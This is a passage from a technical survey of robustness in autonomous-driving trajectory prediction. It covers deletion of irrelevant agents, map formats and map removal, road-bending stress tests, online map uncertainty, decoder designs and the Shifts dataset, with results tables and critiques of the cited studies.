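The paper describes the improvement from 21.5% to 9.9% as a 54% gain in robustness without a significant loss of accuracy. Accuracy is similar on the standard Waymo benchmark, where CRiTIC's error is 0.603 m and MTR's is 0.605 m. But in this table, at the setting that gives the 54% gain, CRiTIC's ordinary error is 15% higher than MTR's. MTR also remains more accurate after the irrelevant agents are removed, so a planner would be better off with its forecasts even though it is the less robust model. The gates agree only loosely with human judgement, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.373, where 1 would be perfect and a random ranking would score about 0.13, the share of causal agents.

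Ahmadi and colleagues argue that a sensitivity figure means little without a measure of how much the network uses its neighbours, because a network with every gate closed ignores all other agents and is perfectly robust to their removal. Makansi and colleagues showed that this concern applies to older models by measuring how much each input contributed to the accuracy of Trajectron++ and of PECNet, which uses attention to combine information across pedestrians. On ETH/UCY, drone footage from Stanford and nuScenes, neighbours contributed almost nothing to either model's accuracy, which came from the target's own past. On basketball recordings, where players constantly react to each other, the models did use their neighbours. Both the recurrent Trajectron++ and the attention-based PECNet would probably have done well in a deletion test on ETH/UCY, because they barely used the neighbours being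 deleted.

### Objections to the labels

The test assumes that deleting the non-causal agents does not change the correct prediction. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) dispute this on two grounds in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*.

One limitation of the benchmark is that its labels miss indirect influence. If the recording car drives behind a queue of five cars, people were supposed to mark only the car directly ahead under the labelling policy. But when the first car brakes, the effect reaches the recording car a few seconds later through the others, so a predictor is right to use the first car's motion. When the test deletes the first four cars, that predictor's forecast changes because it has lost useful information, and the benchmark counts the change as a fault. A model that uses only the nearest car avoids this penalty. The benchmark could therefore penalise attention, which can connect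 any two agents in one step, more than a network with shorter reach.

The other objection is that people judged agents one at a time, while the test removes them all together. Two pedestrians may both be blocking a car, so that its path changes only if both are removed. Rahimi and colleagues simulated pedestrians who follow fixed collision-avoidance rules, deleted agents and ran the same scene again, which no one can do with real traffic. The simulated pedestrian often changed course once more than two individually irrelevant neighbours had been removed. How often this happens with the Waymo labels is unclear. Labellers would probably mark both pedestrians blocking a car, since they did not have to imagine each removal separately. One vote was also enough to mark an agent, which makes such omissions less likely.

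The true effect of each agent is known in the simulator, so the researchers could compare it with each predictor's estimate. Across six predictors, the error in the estimated effect was 0.024 to 0.049 m for irrelevant agents, 0.330 to 0.723 m for agents with direct influence and 0.354 to 0.724 m for those with indirect influence. They conclude that current models are already partly robust to irrelevant agents and that the bigger problem is underestimating the relevant ones. The claim about robustness is the weaker of the two, because they removed only one agent at a time, the mildest deletion possible, and because a predictor that underestimates every agent's influence will be nearly right about agents that have none.

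Their remedy is to train on the simulated effects. An extra loss term penalises the network unless deleting an agent with a larger true effect changes its internal features more than deleting one with a smaller effect. When they added this to AutoBot, a small transformer, and trained it on ETH/UCY, the average error of a single prediction fell from 0.517 m to 0.494 m. With a quarter of the real data, the error was 0.516 m, about the same as that of the original model trained on all of it. The remedy from the CausalAgents study, dropping irrelevant simulated agents from the training scenes, did no better than adding simulated data without dropping any (0.508 m and 0.507 m respectively).

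### Different training runs, different neighbours

Jost and colleagues approached the question with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. For a given scene, they add the neighbours to the input one by one in many random orders and record how the prediction error changes each time an agent joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average change. In the case of the two blocking pedestrians, each gets half the credit, whereas removing one at a time would give both of them none. The method can also show that an agent made the forecast worse. They then compared each model's minADE with all neighbours, with none, and with only the neighbours that had helped:

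| Model | Data | All neighbours (m) | No neighbours (m) | Only helpful neighbours (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 1.116 | 0.961 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 1.024 | 0.882 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.893 | 0.695 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.841 | 0.667 |

All four are transformer-based. On nuScenes, neighbours improved the forecasts by only 6 to 7%, which fits the paper's main conclusion that harmful agents nearly cancel out the helpful ones. The Waymo results don't fit it, because neighbours reduced the error by about a fifth there and removing the harmful ones gained less than 1%. The last column also overstates the benefit of filtering, because the researchers needed the recorded future to know which agents had helped. Choosing in hindsight would lower the error even if the harm had been random.

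When Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting points, the five copies agreed on which neighbours were helpful hardly more often than chance, whereas five runs of a single trained copy agreed closely. A network's dependence on a particular neighbour is therefore stable once it is trained, but largely due to chance in its training. Studies usually test only one copy per architecture, so their results reflect this chance variation as well as the design.

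Shapley values for MTR showed that the agents humans had labelled causal were only slightly more likely than others to improve the forecast. Yet deleting the causal agents changed MTR's error by 61.7%, compared with 12.7% for the far more numerous non-causal ones. These findings are compatible because deletion measures the size of an agent's influence, while the Shapley test measures whether that influence helps. MTR responds mainly to the agents that people consider relevant, but the response often makes the forecast worse.

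Their own remedy is an information bottleneck that compresses the neighbours' features before the network combines them with the target's. It lowered sensitivity to non-causal agents from 12.7% to 11.6% for MTR and from 17.0% to 14.8% for EDA, and slightly improved the accuracy of both. Sensitivity to causal agents also fell, from 61.7% to 58.1% for MTR and from 72.7% to 65.6% for EDA, so part of the reduction comes from using neighbours less. On Waymo's joint task, the same module made the BeTop predictor less accurate, raising its minADE from 0.988 m to 1.018 m.

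## How the road is read, and what missing maps and unfamiliar layouts do

A predictor can infer part of the road's course from the cars parked along it, but it relies mainly on a map. Most self-driving research uses high-definition (HD) maps, which are surveyed to within a few centimetres and show lane boundaries, centrelines, crossings and signs. Forecasting models take only a simplified extract, mostly lane lines and road edges, as an image, a graph of connected lanes, or a list of lane segments.

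### Image, graph or list of segments

MotionCNN reserves three of its 25 image channels for the road, and the convolutional network has to find the lanes in the pixels. If each pixel covers half a metre, the 224-pixel image is 112 m across, a 3.5 m lane is seven pixels wide, and rounding can move a lane edge by up to 25 cm. With the agent in the middle, the image ends 56 m ahead, but a car at 50 km/h covers 111 m in Waymo's eight-second prediction horizon. Smaller pixels reduce the rounding error, but halving their width quadruples the number needed to cover the same area. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Rahimi and Alahi, 2024) lists the limited field of view among the drawbacks of images.

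Images can express uncertainty about the road more easily than the newer formats. In *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024), Gu, Song and colleagues point out that each cell of a grid can hold a probability, such as the chance that a kerb is there. A list of exact coordinates has no obvious place for such probabilities.

A lane graph keeps the exact coordinates and adds the connections between segments. Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold the features of one lane segment. For each type of connection $r$ (previous, next, left, right), a matrix $A_r$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if segment $j$ stands in that relation to segment $i$, and 0 otherwise. One layer of graph convolution computes

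$$Y = XW_0 + \sum_{r} A_r X W_r$$

with learned matrices $W_0$ and $W_r$. Each segment's new features combine its own old ones with those of the segments linked to it. The method assumes that the links are right. If the map-maker forgot to connect a right-turn lane to the road that leads into it, the corresponding entry is 0, and nothing about the turn reaches the approach road through this link, however accurately the map places both lanes. Information also moves only one link per layer, so LaneGCN adds links that skip several segments at once.

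Transformers usually take the road as a plain list. Rahimi and Alahi describe the input as an array of $S$ segments with $K$ points each, where every point has two coordinates and a direction. A small network turns each segment into a vector, and attention weights each vector by how much it matters to the agent. Nobody has to specify how the segments connect, but the network must infer from the geometry which lane leads into which. $S$ has to be capped because attention takes more compute as the number of elements grows. QCNet, for example, has a limit of 80 map elements on Waymo data. At a large junction, the nearest 80 elements may all belong to the junction, and the network gets no information about the road beyond it. Attention weights also sum to one, so irrelevant lane segments can take weight from relevant ones, as parked cars can.

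These formats overlap. VectorNet, for example, first combines the points of each line and then passes information between lines with an attention layer, though researchers class it as a graph network.

### Taking the map away

In the benchmark by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, the complete loss of the road information affects only the two models that use a map. The errors are minADE in metres over eight seconds:

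| Model | With map | Map removed | With map, after retraining | Map removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | – | – |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 5.16 | – | – |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 (+110.79%) | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 (+71.64%) | 1.56 | 1.81 |

Without a map, MotionCNN lost more accuracy than MultiPath++. The two started from almost the same error, so this holds in both metres and percentages. Both still did much better than the two models that never use a map, but this is weak evidence of robustness because those two also lack information about neighbours and produce only one path.

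Retraining reversed the order of the two models. Without a map, the retrained MotionCNN had an error of 1.59 m and the retrained MultiPath++ 1.81 m. Retraining removed 87% of MotionCNN's extra error, so most of that error came from an input unlike anything in training, and only a small part from the missing information. For MultiPath++, retraining removed about half of the extra error and made the model 16% worse with the map present. Relative degradation after retraining is 16.03% for MultiPath++ and 17.78% for MotionCNN, which makes MultiPath++ look slightly more robust although its error is higher both with and without the map.

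Removing the road from the input sometimes improved a forecast, and the retrained MotionCNN did better without it for about half of the agents. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the models have not learned the true relationships in the scene. A less worrying explanation for some of these cases is that any shift in the set of predictions will bring the best path closer to the truth in some scenes and further away in others.

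The test compares a convolutional model with a partly recurrent one and includes no transformer. The other figures each come from a single model. According to *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the recurrent Trajectron++ had a 22% lower average error with a map than without one, so its error was 28% higher when the map was missing. *Mind the map!* (2023) cites a 10% loss for a common forecasting method without an informative map. The models and datasets differ too much for a ranking, but the figures suggest that a map adds modest accuracy beyond what the tracks provide.

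### Bending the road

Average scores on ordinary scenes can miss a model's failure to use the map, because most drivers keep moving as they were. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021), Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues tested for this failure by bending the road ahead of the car in Argoverse 1 scenes. They left the road behind it unchanged, so the car's past track alone gave no hint of where it should go next.

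They first rotate the scene so that the car drives along the $x$ axis, and then shift each point of the road sideways:

$$(x,\ y) \rightarrow (x,\ y + f(x - b)), \qquad f(u) = 0 \text{ for } u < 0$$

The bend begins $b = 5$ m ahead of the car, and $f$ can take one of three shapes. A smooth turn follows a curve such as $0.002u^3$ for the first 10 m. By then the road has moved 2 m sideways and turned about 31 degrees, and it continues straight in its new direction. A double turn adds a second turn in the opposite direction. A ripple road follows a cosine wave, such as one that swings 12 m to the side and back every 59 m.

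A car can take such a bend safely only up to a certain speed. The researchers compute this limit from the tightest radius $R$ in the new road, $v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.7. The smooth turn above has a tightest radius of about 12.7 m, so its limit is about 34 km/h. If the recorded car was faster, they slow its past track down to the limit.

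They then search up to 60 settings for the bend that puts the largest share of the predicted points off the road, separately for each model. LaneGCN represents the convolutional family. WIMP combines recurrent encoders with attention to lanes, and DATF is a flow-based model, which turns random numbers into paths by a series of reversible steps. The fourth predictor is a fixed rule that follows the centre of the lane. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the scored path leaves the road at least once:

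| Model | Original roads | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple road | Worst of all bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Lane-following rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original roads the learned models rarely failed, and the researchers traced more than 90% of those failures to errors in the map's drivable area. On the bent roads, two of the three models failed in about two-thirds of scenes and the other in four-fifths. The rule never failed, so a car could drive these roads and the map contained enough information to predict that it would stay on them.

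The last column gives the share of scenes in which at least one of the bends makes the model fail, so it is a worst case rather than the failure rate on a typical bend. The learned models' scores are also not strictly comparable with each other, because the researchers scored LaneGCN on its most probable path but scored WIMP and DATF, which give no probabilities, on the path closest to the true one. The difference between 63% and 66% therefore means little. None of the designs tested is a transformer.

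The models share at least part of the weakness. Bends that the search chose to make LaneGCN fail also sent WIMP off the road in 61% of cases and DATF in 82%. To check that such roads exist, Bahari and colleagues sampled 20,000 map squares from each of four places (New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico), looked for layouts similar to the generated ones, and found real places where the models also failed. These examples don't show how often the models fail in those places.

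They suspect the cause is the training data, where a car's past path usually predicts its future one, so a network can score well while making little use of the map. Fine-tuning LaneGCN for ten more rounds on a mixture of original and bent roads lowered the worst-case failure rate from 66% to 46%, and the share of predicted points off the road from 23% to 14%. Its errors on the original roads stayed at 1.35 m on average and 2.98 m at the end of the path. But the retraining bends came from the same three formulas as the test bends, and the model still failed on at least one bend in almost half of the scenes.

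### The same test with lane coordinates

Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on Track*, repeated the test with LaneGCN and a reimplementation of MultiPath++. They report the total probability that a model gives to paths that leave the road. For each type of bend, they use the worse of the left and right results. They also tried a baseline that uses no map and extends the car's motion with six fixed accelerations.

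Their main interest was a change of coordinates. In a Frenet frame, a point's position is its distance along a lane's centreline and its sideways distance from it. A car that follows a winding lane then moves in a straight line, so a bent road looks much like a straight one to the network. Their wrapper finds every lane sequence that the car could follow, converts the scene into the frame of each, runs the unchanged network on it and converts the predictions back. The percentages below are off-road probabilities, and the last column is minADE on the original scenes:

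| Model | Original roads | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple road | Ordinary minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 0.645 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.7% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 72.9% | 0.772 |
| Constant acceleration | 14.5% | 58.2% | 57.6% | 61.9% | 2.659 |
| LaneGCN, lane coordinates | 1.1% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.737 |
| MultiPath++, lane coordinates | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 0.837 |
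| Constant acceleration, lane coordinates | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 2.410 |

On the bent roads, MultiPath++ left the road more often than the baseline, which has no map. LaneGCN did better than the baseline on single turns and about the same on the other two shapes. LaneGCN's lane graph may have helped it fail far less often than MultiPath++ on single turns, but the two networks differ in much more than their map format.

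Hallgarten and colleagues also tested whether the models fail because they rely too heavily on the past track. They trained some versions without the target car's history in half of the scenes, and others without it in any scene. Neither change helped. On double turns, LaneGCN's off-road probability was 59.6% when half of the training scenes lacked the history and 68.6% when all of them did. For MultiPath++, the figures were 69.7% and 73.8%. If reliance on the past were the whole cause, the models trained without any history should have followed the bend. The unfamiliar shape of the road is probably also a cause, which fits the success of lane coordinates, since they make the shape familiar again.

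Lane coordinates lowered the off-road probability by more than 90% for both networks, so the choice of frame mattered far more than the choice between these two networks. However, with six paths, the wrapper raised the ordinary error by 14% for LaneGCN and 8% for MultiPath++, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that average performance does not suffer. Part of the increase comes from picking six paths out of the many that the wrapper generates. An off-road figure alone proves little, since the constant-acceleration baseline almost never leaves the road in lane coordinates but still has more than three times LaneGCN's error.

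### The same test on transformers

Rahimi and Alahi ran the altered-road test on two transformers, Wayformer and AutoBot, using 2 seconds of history and a 6-second horizon. Their off-road score measures how far the predictions stray:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(\phi(y^i_t) + m,\ 0\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of predicted paths and $\phi$ is the distance from a predicted point $y^i_t$ to the edge of the drivable area, negative if the point is inside. Because of the margin $m$, points very close to the edge also count. Scores for bent roads are averages over many bends of different shape and sharpness, without a search for the worst one.

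| Model | Dataset | Ordinary minADE (m) | Off-road score, original roads | Off-road score, bent roads | Off-road score, bent roads, with penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | nuScenes | 1.27 | 1.93 | 4.69 | 3.34 |
| Wayformer | nuScenes | 1.08 | 2.73 | 8.89 | 7.41 |
| AutoBot | Argoverse 2 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 4.16 | 1.69 |

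Both transformers, Wayformer and AutoBot, strayed much further on bent roads. On both datasets, Wayformer was more accurate than AutoBot on ordinary data but did worse on bent roads. On Argoverse 2, Wayformer's off-road score rose sixfold and AutoBot's rose fourfold. A network that attends to a list of lane segments evidently doesn't necessarily follow the road.

This comparison covers only one family of models. Its scores are not comparable with the failure rates of LaneGCN or MultiPath++, because one predicted path that ends far off the road can raise a distance score a great deal but counts only once in a rate. The horizons, datasets and choice of bends also differ. A fair comparison would run a transformer, LaneGCN and MultiPath++ on the same bends with the same measure, which none of these studies does.

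The last column comes from networks whose training loss included the off-road score itself, which penalises every predicted path that leaves the road, not only the one closest to the recorded path. The ordinary error hardly changed, though AutoBot's on Argoverse 2 fell from 0.92 m to 0.86 m. Rahimi and Alahi report an average reduction of 37% on bent roads, but their results give that figure only if one takes the better of two trained versions in each of the four cases. The version with all three of their extra loss terms averages 26%, and the one with the off-road penalty alone averages 30%. Like the lane coordinates, the penalty would work with any family of network.

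Navarro and colleagues also split scenes by road environment, again only for transformers.

### Maps estimated by the car

Surveyed maps are expensive and cover only some cities. An alternative is online mapping, in which the car estimates the road layout from its cameras while driving. Gu and colleagues connected several online mappers to two predictors on nuScenes, using 2 seconds of history to predict the next 3 seconds. DenseTNT, which encodes the map with VectorNet, represents the graph approach, and HiVT represents transformers.

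The estimated maps cover 60 m by 30 m around the car and end 30 m ahead of it, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 42 m during the three-second forecast. The mappers supply road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. Only one version also outputs lane centrelines, which are important for forecasting. The maps are worse farther from the car, behind parked vehicles and in car parks, where the mappers struggled to tell the roadway from the parking spaces.

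An ordinary mapper passes on such guesses as if they were certain. Gu and colleagues changed the output so that each coordinate of a map point comes with an estimate $\mu$ and a spread $b$, the two parameters of a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak and heavy tails. For a true coordinate $v$, the training loss is

$$\log(2b) + \frac{|v - \mu|}{b}$$

A larger $b$ increases the first term and reduces the second term's penalty for errors. For a given error, the sum is smallest when $b$ equals the size of the error. The network therefore learns to give a wide spread to points where its errors are usually large, such as those on a kerb hidden by a parked van. The predictor receives $\mu$, $b$ and the probabilities of each type of map element, and can learn to rely less on uncertain points.

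Across the combinations of mapper and predictor, adding map uncertainty cut prediction errors by up to 15% and made training converge up to 50% faster. The experiment includes a graph model and a transformer, but it measures what uncertainty adds to each and doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The two predictors also generate paths in different ways, and the team changed HiVT's map input from short line pieces to single points so that each point could carry its own uncertainty.

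Later work refines these uncertainty estimates. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) replaces the two separate spreads with a covariance, which can represent a point as uncertain along the road but not across it, whatever the road's direction. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) separately estimates uncertainty about a point's position and about what kind of map element it is. *Accelerating Online Mapping and Behavior Prediction* skips the list of coordinates and gives the predictor the mapper's internal features directly, arranged as a top-down grid, which improves accuracy by up to 29% on nuScenes. A grid may therefore be the better format for estimated maps, although the field had moved from images to vectors for surveyed ones.

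*VectorMapNet* (2022) tested a single transformer, mmTransformer, on the tracks alone, the tracks with the true map, and the tracks with an estimated map. The estimated map improved the forecasts considerably over tracks alone, though estimated maps still fall short of surveyed ones. *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasting with the inputs a real car would have. According to *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026), it found that curated maps consistently gave better predictions than online maps or none. This result ranks map sources but doesn't show which family of predictors copes best with a poor map.

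### Coarse and outdated maps

Ordinary navigation maps exist almost everywhere, but they contain far less lane detail than HD maps. *Exploring Navigation Maps for Learning-Based Motion Prediction* (2023) reports that two predictors tested on Argoverse did significantly better with navigation maps than with no map, and came close to their performance with HD maps. Because HD maps go out of date quickly, *OSM vs HD Maps* (2023) uses the free OpenStreetMap for long-horizon forecasts with a transformer based on HiVT. If a coarse map is nearly as good as an exact one, centimetre accuracy probably contributes little to these scores, though both results concern average error and not the rare scenes in which a driver has to turn.

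These studies replace the map with a coarser one, which is a different problem from a precise map that is out of date because the junction has been rebuilt. The altered-road test may even be misleading about outdated maps, because its map is correct and the past track doesn't show the bend, so a network that relies on the map does well. If the map were outdated, a predictor in lane coordinates would tend to send a car round a bend that no longer exists, while a LaneGCN that mostly extends the past motion might predict correctly because it neglects the map and follows the track. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends combining the surveyed map with live sensor data to catch road closures and changed signs, though the extra processing slows down each forecast.

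## How several futures are produced and given probabilities

Once the encoder has combined the tracks, the other road users and the road, the decoder turns the result into a handful of paths, each with a probability. The forecast can fail here because none of the paths turns right when the car does, or because one turns right but has a probability so low that the planner ignores it.

### Recurrent steps, anchors, queries and tokens

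A recurrent decoder predicts one position at a time. Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*, describe a typical one built on a GRU. The encoder's summary of the scene becomes the first memory $Z_0$, the first output $Y_0$ is zero, and each later step computes

$$Z_t = g_{\text{enc}}(Y_{t-1}, Z_{t-1}), \qquad Y_t = g_{\text{dec}}(Y_{t-1}, Z_t)$$

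If each step outputs a Gaussian instead of a point, the decoder can produce several futures by sampling. A first sample slightly to the left moves the next Gaussian further left, so small early differences can grow into different manoeuvres. During training, the decoder can receive either the true previous positions or its own samples. If it receives only true positions, it is never trained to continue from its own errors. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) found that training with the decoder's own samples gave significantly better results on every dataset and metric they tried.

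MultiPath, the convolutional model with fixed anchors, describes the future $y$ of an agent in scene $x$ as a weighted mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\big(y_t;\ a^k_t + \mu^k_t(x),\ \Sigma^k_t(x)\big)$$

The anchor paths $a^k$ are fixed, and for each one the network outputs a probability $\pi_k$, a correction $\mu^k$ and a spread $\Sigma^k$. The network can make a right-turn anchor improbable but cannot remove it. The software may still drop that path afterwards, when it keeps only the six most probable ones.

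The modes in a transformer decoder have no such fixed meaning. Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, copy the target agent's vector once per mode and add a different learned vector to each copy. The resulting queries attend to one another and to the encoded lanes and agents, and each becomes a path. The query that yields a right turn in one scene may yield a slow straight path in the next.

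Token-based models such as MotionLM sample a path one short movement at a time, and the path's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Any manoeuvre with a nonzero probability can be sampled, but rare ones take many samples to appear. A turn with a probability of 1% is missing from 94% of sets of six samples, 53% of sets of 64 and 0.6% of sets of 512. Even if the turn is sampled, it can be lost when the samples are reduced to six paths.

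### Training only the closest path

Scoring all $K$ paths against the one recorded future removes their diversity. Malinin and colleagues prove this for the confidence-weighted error, which multiplies each path's average error by its probability and adds up the results. Because the terms are added, the best position for each path does not depend on the others, and all paths share the same best position, a median of the possible futures. At a T-junction where half the cars go left and half go right, every path then goes straight on.

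They illustrate this with an endpoint that is equally likely to lie near +10 or near −10. Predicting both points gives a weighted error of 201.5, while placing both predictions at 0 gives 101.5, so the useless prediction scores better. Their figures appear to use squared distances, although their definition uses unsquared ones. With unsquared distances, the errors would be about 10.4 and 10.0, so the useless prediction would still score better, but only slightly.

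A mixture likelihood avoids the problem because the sum over paths sits inside a logarithm. With all spreads fixed at 1 m, the loss and the share $r_k$ of the correction that goes to path $k$ are, up to a constant,

$$L = -\ln \sum_k c_k\, e^{-d_k/2}, \qquad r_k = \frac{c_k\, e^{-d_k/2}}{\sum_j c_j\, e^{-d_j/2}}, \qquad d_k = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert y_t - \hat y^k_t \rVert^2$$

where $c_k$ is the path's probability. Take two equally probable paths with 25 time steps, one 1 m off throughout and the other 2 m off. Then $d$ is 25 and 100, and the second path's share is about $5 \times 10^{-17}$. In practice this loss corrects only the closest path, and many predictors simply apply that rule directly.

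Correcting only the predicted path closest to the recorded one keeps the alternatives distinct, because a recorded left turn doesn't change the right-turn path. But a path that is never the closest never improves. MultiPath reduces this risk by matching each recorded path to the nearest fixed anchor. Each anchor therefore keeps its share of the training examples even if its current output is poor, which isn't guaranteed with learned queries.

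The rule also leads a network to drop unlikely manoeuvres completely. Suppose a car will either continue straight, ending anywhere along a 20 m stretch with equal chance, or turn, ending 20 m from that stretch. With six paths, the network can put all six on the straight or reserve one for the turn. Five evenly spaced paths leave an average distance of 1.00 m on the straight and six leave 0.83 m, so the sixth path is worth 17 cm there. Reserving a path for the turn pays only if the turn has a probability above about 0.8%:

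| Probability of the turn | Average distance, one path for the turn | Average distance, all six on the straight |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 m | 1.22 m |
| 0.5% | 1.00 m | 0.93 m |

If a change in the scene lowers the network's estimate of a turn's probability from 2% to 0.5%, the turn abruptly drops out of the best set of six futures. This may be why Scene Transformer stopped predicting the driver's right turn in the CausalAgents test. Real networks only approximate the best set, but training pushes them toward it whether the encoder uses attention, as in Wayformer, or LSTMs, as in MultiPath++.

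### Ruling out impossible paths

A decoder that outputs coordinates without physical constraints can produce motion that no car could follow, yet this adds little to the distance error. If a predicted path sampled ten times a second alternates between 5 cm left and 5 cm right of the true path, the error is 5 cm, but the implied sideways acceleration is $0.2 / 0.1^2 = 20$ m/s², about twice that of gravity.

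Trajectron++ avoids this for cars with its simple vehicle model, which turns a predicted turning rate $\omega$ and acceleration $a$ into positions. With speed $v$ and heading $\varphi$, the position follows from

$$\dot x = v\cos\varphi, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\varphi, \qquad \dot\varphi = \omega, \qquad \dot v = a$$

The velocity always points along the heading, so the predicted car can't slide sideways, and its position can't jump. The car can still turn while stationary, because $\omega$ does not depend on $v$. A bicycle model prevents this by computing the turning rate as $(v/\ell)\tan\delta$, where $\delta$ is the steering angle and $\ell$ is the wheelbase.

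The vehicle model also depends on the measured heading. A decoder with free coordinates can learn to ignore a wrong heading, as the retrained models did in the benchmark by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues. With a vehicle model, a wrong heading makes the predicted path start in the wrong direction, unless the network immediately outputs a very high turning rate or the designer computes the initial heading from past positions. The benchmark did not include a vehicle model.

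The other common constraint is a smooth curve. The network outputs a few control points $P_j$, and a polynomial of degree $n$ over the horizon $T$ gives the path:

$$\hat y(t) = \sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \Big(\frac{t}{T}\Big)^{j} \Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^{n-j} P_j$$

A degree-6 curve needs seven control points, whereas a six-second path sampled ten times per second needs 60. The curve can't jitter, but it can still show a car sliding sideways, and widely spaced control points can imply impossible speeds. It also makes emergency stops look smoother than they were. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, reports that polynomials of moderate degree reproduce recorded motion closely without limiting accuracy, and that a generator built on them produces more physically consistent traffic than conventional baselines. Yao claims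 that this benefit extends to unfamiliar datasets.

| Output format | Rules out | Still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Free coordinates | nothing | jitter, jumps, sliding sideways |
| Fixed anchors with small corrections | paths unlike any anchor | jitter |
| Controls through a vehicle model | jumps, sliding sideways | turning on the spot, extreme braking unless capped |
| Polynomial curve | jitter | sliding sideways, extreme accelerations |
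| Movement tokens | single steps outside the vocabulary | sequences of steps that no car could drive |

None of these formats guarantees that predicted cars stay on the road or avoid hitting each other. Any of them can be used with any encoder, so a physically plausible output is weak evidence of whether the encoder is recurrent, convolutional or attention-based.

### The Shifts dataset

Malinin and colleagues released Shifts to test whether models stay accurate on unfamiliar data and signal when they are likely to be wrong. Its driving part has 600,000 scenes from the test cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Each scene has five seconds of history and five seconds to predict, at five samples per second. The standard training set contains 388,406 scenes, all from Moscow in dry weather. The main test set combines 26,865 scenes of the same kind with 9,939 from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor,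 which include rain, sleet and snow. City and weather change together, so the standard split doesn't show how much each contributes to a loss of accuracy.

The tracks come from the cars' onboard perception, unlike Waymo's offboard ones. They also give each vehicle's heading only up to a half-turn. Yandex deliberately included more scenes in which its own predictor had made mistakes.

Both baselines use a convolutional encoder to read an image of the scene and a decoder to generate the path step by step. One decoder is a GRU, and the other is an autoregressive flow, which turns random numbers into positions. In the larger version, five separately trained copies of a model each generate ten paths, every copy scores all 50, and the software keeps the best five. The corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL) in the next table is the mixture loss from above, averaged over the test cases. The percentages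 show relative degradation.

| Measure (lower is better) | GRU, Moscow | GRU, unfamiliar | Flow, Moscow | Flow, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minADE (m) | 0.777 | 1.014 (+31%) | 0.728 | 0.918 (+26%) |
| Probability-weighted error (m) | 1.028 | 1.299 (+26%) | 1.424 | 1.754 (+23%) |
| cNLL | 57.75 | 95.00 (+65%) | 51.19 | 78.85 (+54%) |
| Area under the retention curve | 9.20 | 16.85 (+83%) | 13.37 | 22.68 (+70%) |

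A retention curve shows how well a model's uncertainty identifies its worst predictions. The evaluator replaces predictions with the true answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average remaining error against the share of predictions kept. If four scenes have errors of 8, 2, 1 and 1, the average is 3. Replacing the worst prediction lowers it to 1, while replacing one of the best lowers it only to 2.75. The area under the curve, R-AUC, therefore falls if the predictions improve or if the uncertainty ranks them better.

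### Whether the probabilities still hold

The ratio of weighted error to minADE gives indirect evidence on the baselines' probabilities. For the GRU model, it is 1.32 in Moscow and 1.28 on unfamiliar data. For the flow model, it is 1.96 and 1.91. The paths got worse on unfamiliar data, but the probabilities didn't add to the decline. This is only a rough check, because the ratio also depends on how widely the five paths spread.

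The figures of Navarro and colleagues allow a more direct check of the probabilities that transformers assign. Subtracting minFDE from brier-minFDE leaves the average of $(1-p)^2$, the penalty for giving the best path a low probability $p$. Six equally probable paths would give a penalty of $(5/6)^2 = 0.694$. The table gives the penalty on familiar and then on held-out Waymo scenes. The held-out scenes are those with the most irrelevant agents (which the test then deletes), the most safety-critical situations, or unusual road layouts.

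| Model | Irrelevant agents | Safety-critical scenes | Road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 0.694 → 0.694 | 0.694 → 0.695 | 0.695 → 0.694 |
| Scene Transformer | 0.453 → 0.570 | 0.466 → 0.490 | 0.458 → 0.504 |
| Wayformer | 0.475 → 0.542 | 0.479 → 0.491 | 0.483 → 0.518 |
| MTR | 0.516 → 0.625 | 0.519 → 0.510 | 0.529 → 0.559 |

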